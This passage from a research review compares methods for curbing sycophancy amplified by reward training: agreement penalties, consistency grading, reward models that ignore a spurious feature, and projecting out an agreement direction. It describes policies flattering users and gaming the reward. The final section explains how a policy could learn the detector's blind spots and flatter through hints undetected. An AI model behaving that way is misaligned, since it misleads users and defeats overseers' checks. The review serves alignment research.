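The penalty subtracts λ from the reward of agreeing responses, but only on prompts that convey a false belief. β is the optimization pressure, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of the base policy's agreeing and correcting responses. Subtracting λ multiplies an agreeing response's weight by exp(−βλ), which equals *m*₀/*m*₁. The average weight of agreeing responses therefore falls from *m*₁ to *m*₀, and training no longer favors them. If corrections already have the larger average weight, the penalty is zero.

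If agreeing with the father always scores 1 point more than correcting him and β = 1, the penalty is 1 point. Training then keeps a 30% agreement rate unchanged instead of raising it to 54%. But the penalty does not always equal the reward gap. In the earlier example, every agreeing response scored 1, a tenth of the corrections scored 5 and the rest scored 0, so the gap was 0.5. The penalty is only about 0.21 at β = 0.2. At β = 1 it is zero, because the corrections that scored 5 already outweigh the agreeing responses.

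Every agreeing response to a prompt loses the same amount, so the penalty doesn't change the ranking among agreeing responses or among corrections. The policy can still learn other things from the reward, such as how to write clearly.

To apply the penalty, a developer has to label which prompts convey a false belief and which responses agree with it. Labeling the prompts requires someone who knows the truth, since a labeler who shares the father's belief would leave his prompt unpenalized. The researchers suggest labeling the responses with a language model judge, a small classifier or a probe on a model's internal activity. The developer also has to estimate *m*₁ and *m*₀ by sampling and scoring responses from the base policy.

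Doing this for every prompt would take a lot of resources and might not generalize, so the researchers also propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, just large enough to stop the average rate of agreement from rising. But this penalty can miss increases in sycophancy on individual prompts. Suppose a base policy agrees half the time on two prompts, β = 1, and the reward favors agreement by 1 point on the first prompt and correction by 1 point on the second. Training moves the agreement rates to 73% and 27%. The average is still 50%, so the shared penalty is zero, even though the policy has become much more sycophantic on the first prompt.

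The penalty also preserves whatever sycophancy the base policy had, which is a serious limit if supervised fine-tuning has already made a model sycophantic, as it had in the small open models described earlier. A developer could choose a larger penalty, but it would no longer be the smallest one that prevents amplification.

The researchers have not trained a policy with their correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Such penalties can work, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty keeps more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

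### Comparing the answer with one given without the opinion

Applying the agreement penalty requires knowing whether the user is wrong. Gaebler and colleagues avoid this requirement by penalizing a change of judgment, which they can measure even for a poem that has no correct rating.

Their grading works in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the prompt to remove any sign of what the user wants to hear. It keeps the facts needed for the task and reproduces the poem or essay exactly. It must not replace the user's opinion with the opposite one.
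2. A fresh copy of the policy answers the rewritten prompt.
3. A grader compares the two answers' verdicts, ratings, recommendations and main concerns, ignoring differences in tone, warmth and length.
4. The grader records whether the original answer moved toward what the user wanted, away from it or neither, and how far it moved on a scale from 0 to 4.

If the reply to the father advised against cake and the fresh copy had no objection to cake, the grader would record a move toward his view. In an earlier version, the grader looked for features such as praise. The researchers replaced that version because praise can be deserved, and penalizing it might make a model colder without making its judgment more independent.

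The sycophancy score is one of 329 criteria that the researchers drew from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The experiments used 89 of the criteria. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's scores, so a developer can see what each criterion contributes. To set the initial weights, the researchers had each of three open models, with 12 to 20 billion parameters, read the constitution and rank responses by how well they followed it.

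The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings *rewarded* it. The corresponding weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Written principles are therefore not enough to make an AI judge's preferences independent of the user's belief. In this case, the researchers could see the unwanted weight and correct it, which would be much harder in an ordinary reward model. They changed the reward to

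*r*_new = *r*_old − *w* × (movement toward the user's wishes + movement away from them)

where *w* is the strength of the penalty.

For training, each model read a poem or mathematical solution that the user had said they liked or disliked, then wrote five reviews of it, one for each rating from 1 to 5. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its highest-reward review for each of 1,000 texts. They then measured how much higher a model rated the same text when the user liked it than when the user disliked it.

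Stronger penalties substantially reduced this difference in all three models. They also reduced it for arguments, a kind of text left out of the training. At the strongest penalties, the remaining difference was smaller than in the other open and commercial models tested. Scores on a general knowledge test did not consistently decline as the penalty increased.

Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained even when reducing it was the top priority in selection. The researchers attribute this partly to grading errors, because a sycophantic review can be selected if the grader mistakenly gives it a low sycophancy score. Averaging several gradings would help but would require more grading.

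The experiment is good evidence that a developer without an answer key can reduce sycophancy by rewarding consistent judgments. But each model learned from a fixed set of five reviews. In reinforcement learning, a model would keep generating new reviews and could find some that please users without triggering the penalty.

### Reward models that ignore a chosen feature

Other researchers try to stop the reward model from learning to favor agreement. They treat agreement as a *spurious feature*, one that often accompanies good responses in the training data but does not make them good.

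Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a score that would stay the same if only the spurious feature changed. Training for this directly would require pairs of responses that differ in nothing else, which are hard to produce. They therefore impose a weaker condition, that responses with and without the feature should have similar distributions of scores. The reward model minimizes

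ordinary preference loss + λ × difference between the two groups' score distributions

A larger λ puts more weight on making the distributions match. Matching them does not guarantee that the feature has no effect on any particular response's score. It can also penalize warranted agreement, because if users are usually right, responses that agree with them are usually better. A second, *conditional* version reduces this problem by comparing preferred responses only with other preferred ones, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

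*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that doesn't require the developer to name the feature. The model splits its internal representation of a prompt and response into two parts and calculates the score from only one. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make that predictor fail. This should leave information relevant to the reward in the first part and irrelevant details, such as length, in the second.

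#### Tests with an added phrase

Both methods did well on tests described as measuring sycophancy, but the tests were very different from real sycophancy. Wang and colleagues used questions where the user tentatively suggested the correct answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected one otherwise, then trained policies with different reward models. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses on 92.67% of test prompts. The first version of their method reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional version to 19.78%.

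The user was right in these prompts, so the phrase was true. A policy could stop using the phrase and still agree with every user, including those who are wrong.

Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which doesn't express agreement with any belief, mostly to preferred responses in Anthropic's preference data. On test data from the same source, an ordinary reward model trained on the altered data was 11.4 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on clean data. Their own reward model was only 1.7 points less accurate.

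In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) test a third method, which trains a reward model so that its internal representation contains as little information as possible about a feature the developer has labeled. They added "Yes, you are right." to training responses and, in the test, to responses that people had rejected. With the most heavily altered training data, where the phrase usually accompanied the preferred response, the ordinary reward model identified the better response 79.7% of the time and their model did so 86.2% of the time. This test is somewhat harder because it puts a flattering phrase on the worse response, but the phrase still has no connection to what the user believes.

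These results show that a reward model can learn to ignore a recognizable string of words. Real agreement can take any wording, so recognizing it requires comparing the response with the user's claim. Raters may also choose a response *because* it agrees with them. Agreement is then a cause of their choices, and a method for finding what explains those choices provides no basis for discarding it, so the developer still has to decide that agreement should not count.

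A more realistic test would use real people's choices between responses that agree, in varied words, with false beliefs and responses that correct them. The researchers would then train a policy with the modified reward model and measure whether the policy corrected more false beliefs while still accepting true ones.

### Removing agreement from a finished reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to correct reward models without retraining them. To find the direction for a bias such as a preference for long answers, they took the average difference in the reward model's last-layer activity between long and short correct answers to the same questions. They then removed that direction before the model calculated its score:

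**h**_new = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

Here **h** is the activity and **p** is the direction, scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes only the part of the activity that points along **p**.

This worked reasonably well for biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. In an older reward model, for example, removing the length direction cut the correlation between length and reward on new data from 0.611 to 0.067. The corrections for these biases barely reduced the models' average accuracy on a general test.

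Agreement was different. The researchers used questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion and measured how often the model favored the answer that matched it:

| Reward model | Favored the user's wrong answer | Favored the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
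| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Most of the newer models told right suggestions from wrong ones far better than DeBERTa did, but even the best favored a wrong suggestion on nearly a quarter of the questions it could otherwise judge correctly.

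When removing an agreement direction from the reward models reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models represent agreement along the same direction as information used to judge quality. That makes sense, since agreeing with a user who is right is a sign of a good answer.

The result doesn't rule out a more selective correction. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic and warranted agreement became nearly unrelated in the later layers of several language models. However, they studied models that write answers, not reward models, and used questions the models could already answer. A reward model can't separate the two kinds of agreement if it has no information on whether the father is right about sugar.

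### Training the answer itself

A developer can also skip the reward and train the policy on examples in which the correct answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Wei and colleagues did this with the PaLM models in 2023. They generated claims with known answers from public language datasets and attached users' opinions at random, so that an opinion gave no clue to the correct answer. They left out claims that a model couldn't judge correctly when no opinion was attached, then briefly fine-tuned the model to give the correct answers. Afterward, the models matched users' views less often on separate opinion questions, and the larger ones mostly stopped agreeing with false sums.

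Consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues tested on Google models, replaces the answer key with the answer the model gives when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion. The training examples come from the current model, so it doesn't learn an older model's style or outdated rules from them.

Wei and colleagues' method can correct a model's mistakes, but only on questions whose answers the developer knows. Consistency training can be used on any question, including what to serve at the party, but it preserves the model's mistakes.

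Neither method changes the reward that a developer might use later. According to the theory of amplification, if that reward favors agreement, optimizing it strongly enough can undo the benefit. No experiment seems to have measured how long the benefit lasts in practice. It may be safest to correct the reward first, or to keep training for consistency while training on the reward.

### Rewards that software can check

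In mathematics and programming, a developer can often avoid using raters' opinions. A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, runs tests or checks a proof. If a student says the answer is 12 and the solution is 14, the program rewards the policy for answering 14. Itai Shapira and colleagues argue that such a reward favors agreement with an error only if the developer has specified it incorrectly, whereas a reward learned from people's choices can favor agreement because the people do.

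Verifiable rewards don't make a user's opinion worthless, however. They make it worth exactly as much as the evidence it provides. In the earlier Bayesian example, hearing "yes" from a user who is right 70% of the time should have moved a model from 20% to about 37%. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that turns out to be true. The expected rewards are:

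| Probability the model reports for "yes" | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 20%, ignoring the user | −0.73 |
| 37%, giving the user's opinion its proper weight | −0.66 |
| 60%, giving it too much weight | −0.77 |

A model with a better estimate of the user's reliability gets more reward here by becoming more accurate. The strict requirement that a stated belief never affect the answer would instead keep the model at 20%. That requirement therefore fits best where the belief adds no evidence, as when a father repeats a popular story about sugar. In other cases, the belief should affect the answer only as evidence about the truth.

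Users' suggestions in the training examples have to be right about as often as they would be in real use, so that the reward encourages the policy to learn how much to rely on them.

A verifiable reward constrains only the behavior it measures. OLMo 3, for example, became more likely to match users' opinions during training with such rewards. A policy can also exploit flaws in the checker, such as incomplete tests.

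Many requests have no verifier. A developer can check what a reply says about sugar against medical evidence, but no program can determine how kindly to say it or whether to serve cake at the party. Itai Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which need not inherit annotators' biases. But sycophancy has a positive weight in Gemma's rankings, so AI feedback can have the same bias.

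One partial solution is to divide the reward. A checker could score the factual claims, and people or a judge model could score the explanation and tone only among replies that pass. Flattery could still earn approval, but not by endorsing a claim that the checker marks as false.

### What policies may learn instead

A penalty on agreement can discourage warranted agreement if the detector recognizes agreement better than truth. If a nurse correctly says that a child's dose is too high, but the labeler or judge model marks her claim as false, the penalty would favor a reply that contradicts her. Comparing the reply with a fresh answer to a prompt that omits her opinion avoids judging the claim, but the model that rewrites the prompt has to distinguish her opinion from her evidence. If it also removes a symptom she reported, the grader will treat a change justified by that symptom as sycophancy.

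A reward that penalizes only movement toward the user's wishes can also make a policy contrarian, because the policy's fresh answers vary randomly. Suppose the policy rates a poem 3 or 4 with equal probability when nobody has expressed an opinion. If the user likes the poem, a rating of 4 will be penalized whenever the fresh rating is 3, which is half the time, and a rating of 3 will never be penalized. The policy can avoid the penalty by always giving 3 to people who like the poem and 4 to people who dislike it. Gaebler and colleagues prevent this by also penalizing movement away from the user's wishes, which they call "performative independence". Under their rule, both ratings have the same expected penalty.

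A similar overcorrection has already happened with length. Developers of several newer reward models had tried to remove the bias toward long answers. Fein and colleagues found that these models penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

A policy may also learn to flatter in ways the penalty doesn't cover. Fein and colleagues warn that biases in preference data tend to be correlated, so suppressing one can redirect the reward to another. A policy penalized for endorsing the father's theory might praise his instincts as a parent and leave the theory uncorrected. Filtering had a similar effect in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, where subtler discouragement replaced an obvious lie.

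Comparing answers with and without the user's opinion cannot expose flattery that doesn't depend on knowing the user. If a policy gives every poem five stars, the comparison shows no difference, because a fresh copy that hasn't seen the opinion also gives five stars. A developer needs a separate standard for excessive praise, and Gaebler and colleagues' criteria include whether feedback is too soft or too harsh.

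Finally, the detector is also a grader, and a policy can benefit from knowing what it misses. Suppose raters score agreement 1 point higher than correction, and a detector catches 80% of plainly worded agreement. A penalty of 1.25 points for each detected case cancels the average advantage, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the detector catches only 20% of agreement conveyed by hints and omissions, such replies still earn an average of 1 − 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.75 points more than correction. Training could make them more common, and a policy that could predict the detector's verdicts might find them sooner.

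The penalty would then have changed which knowledge increases the reward. The policy could still use the father's belief to choose what to hint at, and it could use knowledge of the detector to choose how openly to hint. To test for this, a developer could train against one detector and measure agreement using another, or using human experts who know the facts. If agreement fell according to the training detector but not according to the experts, the policy would have learned to avoid detection rather than to stop deferring.
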